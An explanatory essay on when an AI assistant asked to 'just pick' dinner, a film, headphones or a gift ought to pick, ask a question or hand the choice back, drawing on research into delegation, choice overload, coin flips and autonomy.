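# How AI assistants should respond when users ask them to decide everyday choices

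## What are people asking for when they ask an assistant to decide?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write, program and look things up, but also to make *everyday choices*, such as what to eat tonight, which film to watch, which headphones to buy or what to do with a free evening. These choices come up often, each one matters little, and a bad one is usually easy to undo or live with. A choice becomes a *delegated choice* when the user asks the assistant to make it, for example by telling it to choose a nearby restaurant rather than asking which ones are open.

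A user comes home tired on a Friday and types "just pick dinner for me". Some weeks ago they told the assistant that they want to eat less takeaway, but they have ordered burgers on eight of the last ten Fridays. Their wish to eat less takeaway is a *stated preference*. The assistant can also draw an *inferred preference* from the orders, which is a conclusion about what the user wants based on past behaviour, memory of earlier chats or resemblance to other people. The user's *reflective preference* is what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. The assistant may not know this preference, and the user may not know it when they ask.

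The assistant could answer with a *provisional pick*, a single recommendation that the user can easily reject, such as "Lentil curry, 25 minutes, and tell me if you'd rather order in." It could ask a *clarifying question* before answering, to find out something important that the request leaves open, such as whether there is any food in the house. Or it could list some dinners and let the user choose. Which of these fits depends a good deal on what the user wanted, and the five-word request doesn't make that clear.

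### Different requests in the same words

In *Delegating Decisions*, the marketing researchers Steffel and Williams write that a person who hands a choice to someone else can avoid the effort of choosing, benefit from the other's expertise, and shift some of the responsibility. Some people who ask an assistant to decide also want a tie broken, and some have already decided and want to hear that the decision is all right.

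The most literal reading of the Friday message is that the user could choose dinner but would rather not make the effort. That isn't irrational. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) points out that searching takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops once the best option found so far is worth more than the expected result of searching further. For example, watching a good film now is better than spending an unknown amount of time looking for a slightly better one. The argument makes the strong assumption that the assistant is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data. For this user, the assistant should suggest one dish and perhaps say how long it takes to make, because a list of eight dinners with pros and cons would leave the user with the work they wanted to avoid.

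Suppose instead that the user writes "ramen or curry, just pick". If the user values both equally, then on Villiger's account either choice is rational and the assistant can pick at random. The reply should be short, because a paragraph in praise of ramen would imply a difference that the user has just denied. Villiger distinguishes such ties from *hard choices*, where the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either, so a small improvement to one would not settle the matter. In a hard choice, an assistant can help a person commit to an option and build reasons around that commitment, but there is no hidden ranking for it to reveal. Choices between careers are often hard in this sense, though choices about dinner seldom are.

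*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who treat language models as authorities on personal questions, cites research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to choose between ramen and curry, and is slightly disappointed by "ramen", has found out that they wanted curry. So a pick can be useful even when the user turns it down, provided that turning it down is easy.

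Other users ask because they lack information. Someone comparing two pairs of headphones may not know which has the better microphone, and a visitor to a strange city may not know what is within ten minutes' walk. The assistant's reasons matter as much as its pick, because the user can check them against needs the assistant has no way of knowing about. A good answer also depends on knowledge of the person, and the assistant often has little. In *Menu anxiety?*, the journalist Twiggs tried an AI voice assistant that the delivery company Just Eat had launched as a cure for "menu anxiety" and "choice overload". Twiggs, who is not vegan, told it she was hungry but didn't know what she fancied. It offered something light, like a salad, or something more substantial, such as a vegan burger. She chose the burger, and the assistant recommended Thunderbird Fried Chicken.

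In The Christian Science Monitor's *I trusted AI with daily decisions* (2026), a reporter let ChatGPT plan almost everything for a week. The chatbot had no list of the reporter's values, so it filled the gaps with comfortable, inward activities. A reply to this kind of request should therefore briefly state the assumption it rests on ("I've assumed you eat meat") so the user can correct it.

A user choosing dinner for three guests may know exactly what the options are and still not want to be the one who chose. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and two collaborators, some of them about ordering meals, in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. This user needs a definite pick and a reason they could repeat to the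 guests. A reply that ends by reminding them that the decision is entirely theirs hands back the responsibility they wanted to avoid. But an assistant can't apologise to the guests for a bad curry, and it gives the user fairly little protection from blame.

Reassurance is the easiest of these requests to misread. Someone who asks "I was just going to do pasta, is that OK?" has already chosen. Suggesting a better dinner misses the point, and "yes, pasta's fine" is enough. But approval is useful only if the assistant would sometimes withhold it, which hardly matters for pasta but is important for an expensive pair of headphones with a known fault. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues explained their own requests by saying that they doubt themselves a lot and worry about doing or saying the wrong thing.

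People can also have more than one motive. The Friday user wants to save effort, but they may also want to share responsibility for breaking their resolution about takeaway if the assistant chooses burgers.

### Why people hand over small choices

The usual explanation, and the one Just Eat used in its marketing, is that modern life offers too many options. Under what psychologists call the choice overload hypothesis, adding options can make people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who stopped at it a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of those who stopped at it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who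 stopped at the smaller one. In a companion study, people rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average when they chose from 30 kinds and 6.3 when they chose from six.

Those very large differences have not held up well as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) then pooled every experiment they could find, published or not, that varied the number of options. They measured each result as the difference between the small-set and large-set groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers for overload and negative ones for "more is better". Across 63 data points and 5,036 participants, the mean was 0.02, which is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

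The average effect was zero partly because many effects were near zero and partly because large effects cancelled out. Sampling error could not explain about two thirds of the variation between results, but most of this excess disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and the six lowest effects. They also found that people with clear prior preferences, or with expertise in the product, did better with more options. Journals had been somewhat more likely to publish results that showed overload.

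Five years later Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, went through 99 observations from 7,202 people and asked under what conditions overload appears. They identified four:

- the decision task is difficult;
- the set of options is complex;
- the chooser is unsure of their own preferences;
- the chooser mainly wants to get the choice over with little effort.

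Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of assortment size became significant, contrary to the earlier result. Zhang and Xu say the literature is widely seen as inconsistent, even among its meta-analyses. But the two reviews agree more than their main results suggest on the point that matters for an assistant. In both, overload depends on the chooser, including whether the chooser knows what they want.

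A tired person scrolling through a delivery app, with no particular craving and hundreds of restaurants that differ in price, cuisine and waiting time, meets all four conditions, and one good suggestion would help them. An enthusiast who has read about headphones for a month is in the opposite position, and an assistant that cuts twenty models down to one has probably made things worse. The Friday user is harder to classify, because eight burger orders in ten weeks don't look like uncertainty about what to order. The difficulty may come mostly from the conflict between the habit and the resolution, which a shorter menu wouldn't resolve.

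Steffel and Williams studied when people ask someone else to choose for them. In one of their eight experiments, 366 students were offered free earphones and could either choose a pair or ask the experimenter to choose the pair he or she thought best. When the options were silver earbuds and black over-the-head headphones, an easy choice for most, 11% delegated. When the options were silver earbuds and grey earbuds, 28% did. In a jelly bean tasting, 17% delegated when there were five flavours and 28% when there were 25, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

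People delegated more often to someone who knew the options, but many also delegated to someone who didn't. Participants imagined choosing between two foreign films at a rental kiosk, with a friend offering to help. If the friend had seen both films, 79% delegated a close choice and 57% an easy one. If the friend had seen neither, 54% still delegated the close choice and 30% the easy one. Delegating to a friend who knows nothing about either film is hard to explain as a search for better information. Steffel and Williams attribute it to anticipated regret. People expect to feel bad about a poor outcome if they made the choice, and delegating spares them some of that feeling. In their pilot study, people who imagined disliking an ice cream rated their own responsibility at 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if the server had.

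The evidence for regret as the main motive is weaker than the evidence for difficulty. When Steffel and Williams estimated why people delegate close choices, the feeling of difficulty alone explained by far the larger share of the effect, and difficulty leading to expected regret explained only a small share. They argue that people aren't simply saving effort, because people delegated the choice of a new doctor about equally often whether or not the decision was binding for a year. But making the decision binding raised its rated importance only from 4.56 to 4.93 on a seven-point scale, so this was a weak test of whether importance affects delegation. It seems safest to say that close choices lead people to delegate, and that avoiding blame is one reason among others.

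Being able to delegate a choice can also make people more likely to choose something at all. When participants imagined a shop with 30 teas, 37% bought one if there was no salesperson, and 86% did if a salesperson could choose for them. With only six teas, the salesperson made no difference. Steffel and Williams present this as good for shops, and a delivery company would want an AI salesperson for the same reason. Whether it is good for customers depends on whether they needed what they bought.

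All of these experiments used human surrogates, and many of the choices were imaginary, so it remains open how much responsibility a person can feel they have put on a chatbot. The difference between picking dinner on request and picking it unasked should still matter for an assistant. People tend to resent having a choice taken away, even when they end up happier with the result, and shoppers discount advice they didn't ask for. Steffel and Williams reconcile this with their own findings by noting that their participants gave up the choice voluntarily.

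### How often it happens

Before chatbots were common, people told researchers that they did not want an AI to decide for them. In a 2019 survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan asked Americans how much of each of 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to daily chores, they would leave to an AI. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any of the tasks. Most people wanted to lead and have the AI assist.

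Cheng and colleagues, who give the fullest picture of what people do now, sorted users' messages by the role each one gave the model. For each of four tasks (understanding oneself or others, judging what is right, choosing what to do, writing a message), they paired an *oracle* role with an alternative. In the oracle role, the user asks the model for the judgment or decision itself, and a reply that supplies it is an *oracular response*. In the alternative, the user asks for material to think with. For choosing what to do, the oracle role is the Decision-maker, which makes or approves a decision or selects a single course of action. The alternative is the Strategist, which sets out approaches or options without choosing one. A user who writes "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" is asking for a Decision-maker, while one who writes "What are some options for how I could spend this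 evening?" is asking for a Strategist. A language model did the sorting, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human experts.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to two public collections. They kept 60,376 English prompts with some personal element from WildChat, a large archive of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. ThoughtTrace, from 2026, has 8,526 prompts from 1,058 users. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fell under any of the eight roles. Among messages about choosing what to do, 44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace asked for the decision, while most asked for options.

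Public archives over-represent heavy users, and people tend to keep their more personal chats out of them. So the researchers also built a tool that analysed people's own ChatGPT or Claude histories and let them share only the labels. Fifty-two Americans took part, and their histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Decision-maker was the most frequent role in this group, which few of them had guessed. Its share rose over the period (correlation with time 0.72), while the Strategist's fell (−0.63).

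| Source | Period | Size | Requests to decide or to give options |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2023–2024 | 60,376 prompts | 44% of choosing prompts asked for a decision; Strategist share fell |
| ThoughtTrace | 2026 | 8,526 prompts | 45% of choosing prompts asked for a decision |
| Donated histories | 2022–2026 | 140,834 messages, 52 people | Decision-maker share rose; Strategist share fell |

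The rise deserves some caution. The correlation of 0.72 measures how steadily the share climbed from one three-month period to the next, not how much it climbed. The 52 donors were left from 932 people who began the survey, after a screen that admitted only regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, so one would expect them to have the habit. In WildChat, the Decision-maker share did not rise significantly, although the fall in Strategist requests is consistent with the rise among donors.

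A larger problem for everyday choices is that the typology doesn't account for stakes. "Plan my evening" and "Should I quit my job?" count equally as requests for a Decision-maker. A person who hands over forty dinners and no career decisions would look like a heavy user of oracles. So would someone who had thought a choice through, reached a tie and asked for a coin toss. The rise in these requests may mean that people are giving up serious judgments or that they are finding chatbots handy for picking films, and the counts cannot distinguish the two. If a developer responded by training models to decide less across the whole category, users would lose as much help with dinner as with careers. The typology also leaves out tasks in which the assistant acts for the user, so it would miss an order that an assistant places by itself.

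Developers' own figures provide limited evidence. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of one million conversations and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, meaning a perspective on what to do next as well as information. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, the four largest subjects were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* reproduces the list of subjects, which includes a separate "consumer" category. Since that category ranks below finance, consumer guidance made up at most 11% of the 6%, or fewer than seven conversations in a thousand.

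The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports a figure of 2.1% for queries about "purchasable products" in an OpenAI study of ChatGPT use, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all chats or only of those that sought information. The figure also includes people who only wanted a price. A Stanford study sorted Claude conversations by stakes. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that about 20% involved ephemeral tasks with limited and easily reversible effects, while 12% were high-stakes. The 20% group is close to the definition of everyday choices, but it covers tasks of every sort, including work, and many will have involved no choice at all.

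Requests about food and films are even harder to find in these numbers. Anthropic's guidance study has no category for either, so a request to pick dinner could fall under health, consumer questions or "other". A message as short as "just pick dinner for me" might not have counted as seeking guidance at all.

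## Should the assistant pick, ask a question or hand the choice back?

An assistant can answer "just pick dinner for me" in six main ways. It can name one dish, name a dish with a reason and a runner-up, offer a shortlist, ask a clarifying question, choose one at random, or hand the choice back to the user.

| Reply | A good version | A bad version |
|---|---|---|
| One pick | "Lentil curry. 25 minutes, one pan." | "Lentil curry could be lovely, though pasta is always nice, and there's a lot to be said for soup." |
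| Pick, reason and runner-up | "Lentil curry, since you wanted to cook more. If you're out of lentils, an omelette." | "Lentil curry, because your body will thank you. Runner-up: chickpea curry." |
| Shortlist | "Omelette (10 minutes), lentil curry (25), or order Thai (40, no cooking)." | "Green curry, red curry, yellow curry, massaman or panang." |
| Clarifying question | "Have you got any food in?" | "What cuisine, budget, spice level, cooking time and dietary goals do you have in mind?" |
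| Random draw | "I flipped a coin between the two: ramen." | "I drew one of 200 recipes at random: beef Wellington." |
| Return of the choice | "It's your anniversary, so I'd start from what she likes. Does she have a favourite?" | "Only you can know what you really need tonight. What feels right?" |

The bad example of a single pick mentions three dinners, so it doesn't choose one. A runner-up is useful if it still works when the first pick fails for the most likely reason. If the first pick is a lentil curry, an omelette is a good runner-up because it suits both someone who has no lentils and someone who doesn't feel like curry, whereas a chickpea curry only helps the person without lentils. The options on a shortlist should differ in something that matters tonight, such as effort or waiting time.

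A random draw can break a tie, but drawing from 200 recipes ignores what the assistant knows, including that the user is tired. If an assistant tells a user it flipped a coin, it should have actually run a random number generator.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks a question first is more likely to pick well, but the user has the bother of answering. The question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before choosing, called the *value of information*, outweighs that bother.

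Suppose the assistant is considering Thai food and puts the probability that Thai suits the user tonight at 0.6. A dinner that suits them is worth 10, and one that doesn't is worth 6, since a second-best dinner is still dinner. Picking Thai straight away has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

If the assistant could learn for certain what suits the user by asking one question, it could always choose a dinner worth 10. Asking therefore adds 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 in value, and is worthwhile if the effort of reading and answering the question takes away less than that.

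This assumes that the user is stuck with whatever the assistant names, but in a chat they can type "not Thai" and get something else. If that costs them 1 and the second suggestion suits them, a miss ends up being worth 9, and picking yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.

Now a question is worth asking only if the effort of answering it is less than 0.4. More generally, users have to answer every question, but they have to reject a provisional pick only when it's wrong. Typing "not Thai" takes about as much effort as answering "do you fancy Thai?" So if the assistant learns as much from a rejection as from an answer, picking first is better however unsure the assistant is.

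The assistant often learns less from a rejection. "Not Thai" leaves dozens of dinners open, whereas "there's no food in the house" rules out most of them. If each new suggestion still has a 0.6 chance of suiting the user, they will turn down 0.67 dishes on average before reaching a good one, so a question is worth up to 0.67. The case for asking is stronger when the assistant knows less about the user. If each suggestion has only a 0.2 chance, the user would have to turn down four on average. They would do better to eat the first one whether it suits them or not, which is worth 6.8, and a question that settled the matter would be worth 3.2.

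A question is less useful when the user doesn't know what they feel like eating. If their answer raises the chance of a match only from 0.6 to 0.8, the question is worth 0.8 when they have to accept the pick and 0.2 when they can reject it. A question has no value if the assistant would make the same suggestion whatever the answer, as when it asks about spice levels but would suggest lentil curry to anyone.

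The same arithmetic gives a different result for an expensive pair of headphones. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants them for phone calls or long flights, and the pair it would pick again has a 0.6 chance of being right. On the dinner scale, the right pair is worth 100 and the wrong pair 40. If the user has to keep the pair, picking yields 76 on average, so a question is worth 24. If the user can exchange the wrong pair but loses 15 points to packing, queueing and waiting, picking yields 94 and a question is worth 6. Answering "mostly for calls" is no more work than answering a question about dinner, so the assistant should ask.

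A user can also tell at once that they don't want Thai, but they may learn that a headphone microphone is poor only when colleagues complain, possibly after the return period has ended. The assistant can help them find out sooner by stating its assumption: "I've assumed these are for flights." A user who notices the mistake can correct it before buying, which lowers the value of the result by about 1. If half of the users for whom the assumption is wrong notice, and the other half have to return the headphones, picking yields 96.8 and a question is worth 3.2. Stating the assumption therefore provides some of the benefit of a question, but not to users who skim the reply.

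With a possible allergy, even a small probability is enough to justify asking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone at the table is allergic to peanuts and the assistant doesn't know. A peanut noodle dish is worth 10 if nobody is allergic, and a reaction is worth −1,000, which is probably too mild for a severe one. Then picking yields

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1.

If the assistant could find an equally good dish without peanuts for the allergic guest, the question would be worth 10.1. The user's ability to reject the pick helps only if someone reads the ingredients before eating. A user with a peanut allergy will turn down "peanut noodles" but may not know that a sauce contains peanuts, and a user cooking for friends may not know that one of them is allergic.

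| Case | Picking at once yields | A question pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, user has to accept the pick | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Dinner, rejecting the pick costs 1 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Headphones, no returns | 76 | 24 |
| Headphones, returning them costs 15 | 94 | 6 |
| Peanut dish, 1% chance of an unknown allergy | −0.1 | 10.1 |

An assistant can only estimate these numbers, and it's unclear what "suits" means for a user whose habits and goals conflict. But the order of the cases doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Whether the assistant should pick or ask depends on how bad an unsuitable pick would be and whether the user would notice it in time to reject it.

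An assistant can also get the benefit of a question while asking less of the user. It can give a conditional answer, such as "Omelette if you've got eggs, otherwise the soup in the freezer", which covers both possible replies. Or it can ask once and store the answer for later dinners. This works for an allergy, which will be the same next Friday, but a stored answer about whether the user fancies Thai would soon mislead because that changes from day to day.

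Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that current models rarely ask clarifying questions and instead fill in whatever the user left out. This is usually fine for choosing dinner but often not for choosing headphones, so training a model to ask more across the board would help with headphones but lead to unnecessary questions about dinner.

### What people learn from a pick they dislike

The argument for having the assistant pick first depends on users being able to recognize a wrong pick. They mostly can in matters of taste, and the best evidence for this comes from studies of coin flips.

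Jaffé and Greifeneder (2021), in *This outcome feels right!*, had people rate 50 art posters. Some weeks later the same people chose from pairs of posters they had rated about one point apart. Before choosing, some saw a coin flip recommend one of the two posters, and they rated how right the recommendation felt on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main study, with 114 people, the recommendation felt 1.6 points more right when it was for the poster they had rated higher. The researchers then repeated the test with abstract art and a longer gap, to make the first ratings harder to remember, and found a difference of 1.4 points.

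Jaffé and Greifeneder found no reliable sign that people choose better when they notice their reaction to a coin flip, although popular advice says they will. In the main study, people chose the poster they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with or without a coin, so those without one seem to have known their own taste equally well. A user's "no" to an assistant's suggestion is therefore good evidence about what they want, but this doesn't mean that suggesting a dish helps people find a dinner they like more than one they would have chosen themselves. If a provisional pick helps a tired user, it helps mainly by saving effort.

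An earlier experiment was closer to the Friday problem. Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, asked 78 people to put together an imaginary five-course restaurant meal, choosing between two dishes for each course. Everyone saw a coin toss before each choice, which half treated as suggesting a dish and the other half were told to ignore. The first group reported a stronger immediate feeling about which dish they wanted (3.85 out of 7, against 2.10). Their choices showed no dependable link to the coin's suggestions, so they weren't simply obeying it.

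In a second experiment, 87 people rolled a die that suggested a dish on some rolls and nothing on others. When it suggested a dish, 23% said they were mainly satisfied and 10% mainly annoyed. When it suggested nothing, those figures were 7% and 20%. Most people were indifferent in both cases. Rolling a die and getting no suggestion is roughly comparable to having an assistant hand the choice back.

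Many people have had this experience outside the laboratory. Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020) surveyed 461 Germans for *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?* and found that 46% had flipped a coin to make a decision. Of those, 82% had felt something when they saw the result, and 65% had suddenly known what they really wanted. The last time they flipped a coin, 55% followed the result, 24% did the opposite and 21% made no decision.

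People are still reluctant to leave decisions to chance, so an assistant should limit how often it offers a random draw. In another of these studies, Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder asked 126 people about imaginary choices between things like hotels, restaurants and films. On average, people put their chance of flipping a coin at 32%, and they were most willing to do it for films. For a real decision they were about to make, they put their chance of using any random aid at 17%. Among students facing an important decision, 45% turned down a coin flip if the outcome affected only themselves, and 71% did if it affected other people. Someone cooking for guests will probably also be reluctant to choose the menu by coin flip.

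A suggestion can also make people stop searching. Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder studied decisions such as which medical charity should get some money, and one of them summarised the study for the University of Basel. People who got a suggestion from a coin flip asked for less further information than people who saw no coin, and they stuck to their preliminary choice at least as often. Stopping is welcome when someone has spent twenty minutes scrolling through films. It could be a drawback when someone is choosing headphones, because the information they no longer look for might have changed their mind.

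### When the pick changes the user's mind

A user who flips a coin and dislikes the result has learned something about their own taste, because the result is random and comes without reasons. Their reaction to an assistant's pick is less clear evidence, because the assistant may have guessed what they were leaning towards and agreed with it, and it usually adds reasons, which can be persuasive. Cheng and colleagues make a similar contrast between language models and older oracles, whose ambiguous answers left people room to interpret them.

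In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how the influence of AI advice depends on when people see it. They used the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. Each of 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product on five-point scales three times, once after the seller's description, once after the AI summary and once after a set of four customer reviews. Half of the participants saw the summary before the reviews, and half saw it after. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments while keeping the same structure.

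The researchers estimated that a summary moved people's attitude to the product about 0.9 points in the summary's direction if they saw it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

When the negative summaries came first, they shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. Perhaps participants already liked the products from the sellers' descriptions, so their attitudes had less room to rise. Even so, an assistant that opens its advice on headphones with one complaint from the reviews may decide the user's choice before they have read anything else.

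People also underestimated how much the summary affected their ratings. After each product, they ranked the summary, the reviews and the description by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27 to 28%.

An assistant that asks "which way are you leaning?" before giving its view may still sway the user. All of Wang and colleagues' participants had already given a rating based on the description when they saw the first summary, and it still swayed them. Reading the reviews seems to have weakened the summary's effect. So for an expensive purchase, the assistant would do more for the user's independence by putting the evidence first ("reviewers like the sound, and several say the microphone is poor in wind") and its recommendation last. The study doesn't test this directly, since no participant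 saw a recommendation, and the summaries were more one-sided than real ones. People buying for themselves, with their own money and firmer tastes, may also be harder to sway.

When the only open question is what the user feels like eating, the assistant should suggest a dinner without giving reasons. A bare "Thai?" is easier to react to honestly than a paragraph in favour of Thai food. The assistant should give reasons when it recommends headphones, because the user then has facts to check.

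### Choosing not to choose

We have so far treated handing the choice back as a poor reply because it takes effort and gives the user no information. Some people think it is the respectful reply, because adults should run their own lives and an assistant that decides for them takes away some of that control, even if its picks are good.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who held that autonomy is mainly a matter of second-order attitudes, meaning attitudes towards one's own desires. Someone who wants a burger, for example, can reflect on that desire and accept it or try to change it. For Dworkin, people are autonomous if they can do this and shape their lives accordingly, even if they don't make each choice themselves. Someone who hands over the choice of dinner because they would rather think about other things is exercising autonomy, and the Friday user may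 be doing the same.

Dworkin also argued, in the essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1988), that an extra option can leave a person worse off. The usual assumption, as the teaching notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* explain, is that it can't, because anyone who doesn't want the option can ignore it. But once people have a choice, Dworkin thought, they have to spend time on it or decide not to, and others can hold them responsible for what they do with it. For example, guests can hold a host responsible for the menu if the host could have served something else.

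*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that requiring people to choose can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or steers their choice for their own good. People sometimes want others to choose for them because their attention is limited, or because they know that they lack information or might be biased. Sunstein's main examples are health and retirement plans, which many people would happily leave to an institution they trust. If the institution insists that they choose anyway, it overrides their choice not to, and Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism".

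A user who asks an assistant to pick dinner has decided not to choose for themselves. If the assistant replies "only you can know what you really need tonight" because it thinks working it out would be good for them, it is being paternalistic. The reply sounds modest, but it replaces the user's decision with the assistant's view of what is good for them.

The charge of paternalism is weaker against a chatbot. Sunstein has in mind employers and governments, which can refuse to go ahead until someone fills in a form. A chatbot can't make anybody choose, and a user who gets an unhelpful reply can ask again or decide without it. Handing back a choice about dinner is therefore only mildly paternalistic, and "annoying" may be a better word for it. The assistant's reason also matters. If it hands back the choice because it doesn't know what the user can eat, it isn't overriding them for their own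 good.

In a shorter restatement, *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein favours "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people to choose but lets them opt out and take a default. An assistant can do this briefly by asking, "Curry or pasta? If you don't mind, curry." A user with no preference can then start cooking without replying.

According to Sunstein, whether to choose or delegate depends largely on decision costs, meaning the burden of making the decision, and error costs, meaning the harm from getting it wrong. The calculation above uses the same two quantities, with answering a question as a decision cost and eating the wrong dinner as an error cost. So for small choices, the argument from autonomy and the calculation mostly lead to the same answer. They can lead to different answers when choosing has a value of its own, which neither cost includes.

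A tired person who types five words may never have exercised second-order judgment by thinking about whether they want software to choose their dinner every week. This hardly matters for one Friday, but it does over a year. *Second Order Decisions*, by Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, compares several ways in which people avoid deciding case by case. Firm rules suit someone who faces many similar decisions and gains from planning ahead. Small, reversible steps are better when people have poor information and fear consequences they can't foresee. Delegation suits someone who finds it particularly hard to take responsibility for the decision.

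A single provisional pick is a small, reversible step. But if someone asks the same thing every Friday, the assistant could offer a rule by asking, "Do you want me to suggest something you can cook on Fridays unless you say otherwise?" It would need to ask only once, preferably when the user isn't hungry. The user's answer would be closer to the considered endorsement Dworkin had in mind than accepting individual picks would be, however many they accepted.

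### Reasons to hand some choices back

Two arguments for handing a choice back still hold. The first is that judgment needs practice. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people who merely follow custom gain no practice in knowing or wanting what is best. Cheng and colleagues similarly think that a model's quick, confident answers to personal questions may deprive people of practice at tolerating uncertainty and reaching their own view.

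How much this matters depends on what the practice is for. Someone in their first month of living alone can learn from working out what to cook from a half-empty fridge, but a parent who has cooked for twenty years has had enough practice. Delegating small choices may also leave people more attention for larger decisions, where judgment matters more, so the argument can even support delegating dinner. Mill's point is strongest against a habit of handing over every kind of choice. Whether people who delegate dinner go on to delegate career decisions is an empirical question.

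The second argument is that some choices express what the chooser thinks and feels. In "The Significance of Choice", the philosopher T. M. Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would probably prefer one she had picked. His choice would give the present more meaning because it would reflect his feelings and thoughts about the occasion. If that is right, some choices lose value when somebody else makes them, however well they do it.

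When a user asks what to make for an ordinary dinner at home, both arguments against choosing for them are weak. The choice reveals little about them, and they will have plenty of other chances to practice choosing. An answer like "Lentil curry, 25 minutes" gives them what they asked for. The arguments can be stronger if the user is learning to cook or the meal marks an occasion.

The case for picking a film is less clear, because people develop their taste partly by choosing, sometimes badly, and some enjoy browsing. But people who enjoy browsing seldom ask an assistant to choose for them. When a user does ask, "*Some Like It Hot*. About two hours, black and white, very funny" is a good reply, and a user who answers "nothing old" has still practised their judgment a little. If two people want different films, the assistant could offer a coin flip, which is quick and favours neither of them.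 It should offer the flip before announcing a winner, since people like chance less when a decision affects somebody else.

The expressive argument is strongest for a gift to a partner. Suppose a user writes "just pick a birthday present for my girlfriend, about £50". Instead of immediately suggesting a scented candle, the assistant would do better to reply, "Has she mentioned anything lately that she wanted, or lost, or broke? I'll find something from that." The question is also worth the effort of answering, because the user remembers the facts that matter most and the assistant can't guess them. If he answers that she keeps borrowing his umbrella, the assistant can find her a good one, and the thought behind the present will still be his.

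When a user asks for a present for his girlfriend, the assistant can hand part of the choice back to him without being paternalistic. The reason mainly concerns her, since she will take the present as a sign that he was thinking about her. But the assistant shouldn't insist. If he answers "no idea, the shop shuts in twenty minutes", it should name a present and perhaps suggest that he write the card himself. A £10 gift for an office draw doesn't raise this concern, so the assistant can just pick one.

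### What people say they want

Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories how they would like an AI system to respond to subjective personal questions. The scale ran from 1 (tell them what to do) to 7 (help them reach their own conclusion), with 4 for an equal balance. The average answer was 4.71. Twenty-four people wanted an equal balance, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

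The donors' answer is better evidence of how they see themselves after reviewing their habits than of whether they want an assistant to say "lentil curry" when they ask what to have for dinner. The question covered personal matters of every size and didn't ask about dinner. The donors also answered it after looking at charts of how often they had asked to be told what to think or do. About two thirds of them expressed surprise, and one reported feeling "a little gross". People in that position are likely to say that they want to think for themselves, and they may well mean it.

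The same paper also found that people's choice between replies depended on what they were asked. The researchers showed 200 crowdworkers pairs of replies, one of which supplied a judgment or decision while the other came from a model trained to do so less. The workers favoured the reply that decided when asked which they preferred, but chose the other when asked which would better help them "develop their own interpretation". The wording of the second question strongly hints at the answer, but the results do show that people can tell the two kinds of reply apart and see a use for both.

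An assistant can offer an "equal balance" without a discussion by making a pick and adding a short reason and a runner-up. This gives the user a direction and something to judge it by, which may be all the balance anyone wants when choosing dinner. One donor hoped that models would "work more interactively with me through conversations and questions" instead of handing over answers. That could be very helpful when weighing a job offer, but exhausting when ordering a takeaway.

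## Which preferences should count: stated, inferred or reflective?

The Friday user told the assistant they want to eat less takeaway, but their recent orders are mostly burgers. An assistant that follows the stated preference might suggest a salad, while one that follows the inferred preference will suggest the usual burger. The assistant can't be sure from either preference what the user is in the mood for tonight.

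The user objected to takeaway, not to burgers, so the conflict is narrower than it looks. Burgers cooked at home would fit both what they said and what they seem to like, and the assistant should look for an option like that first. On many Fridays, though, the user will have no mince and no energy to go and buy some. Then the assistant has to decide which preference matters more.

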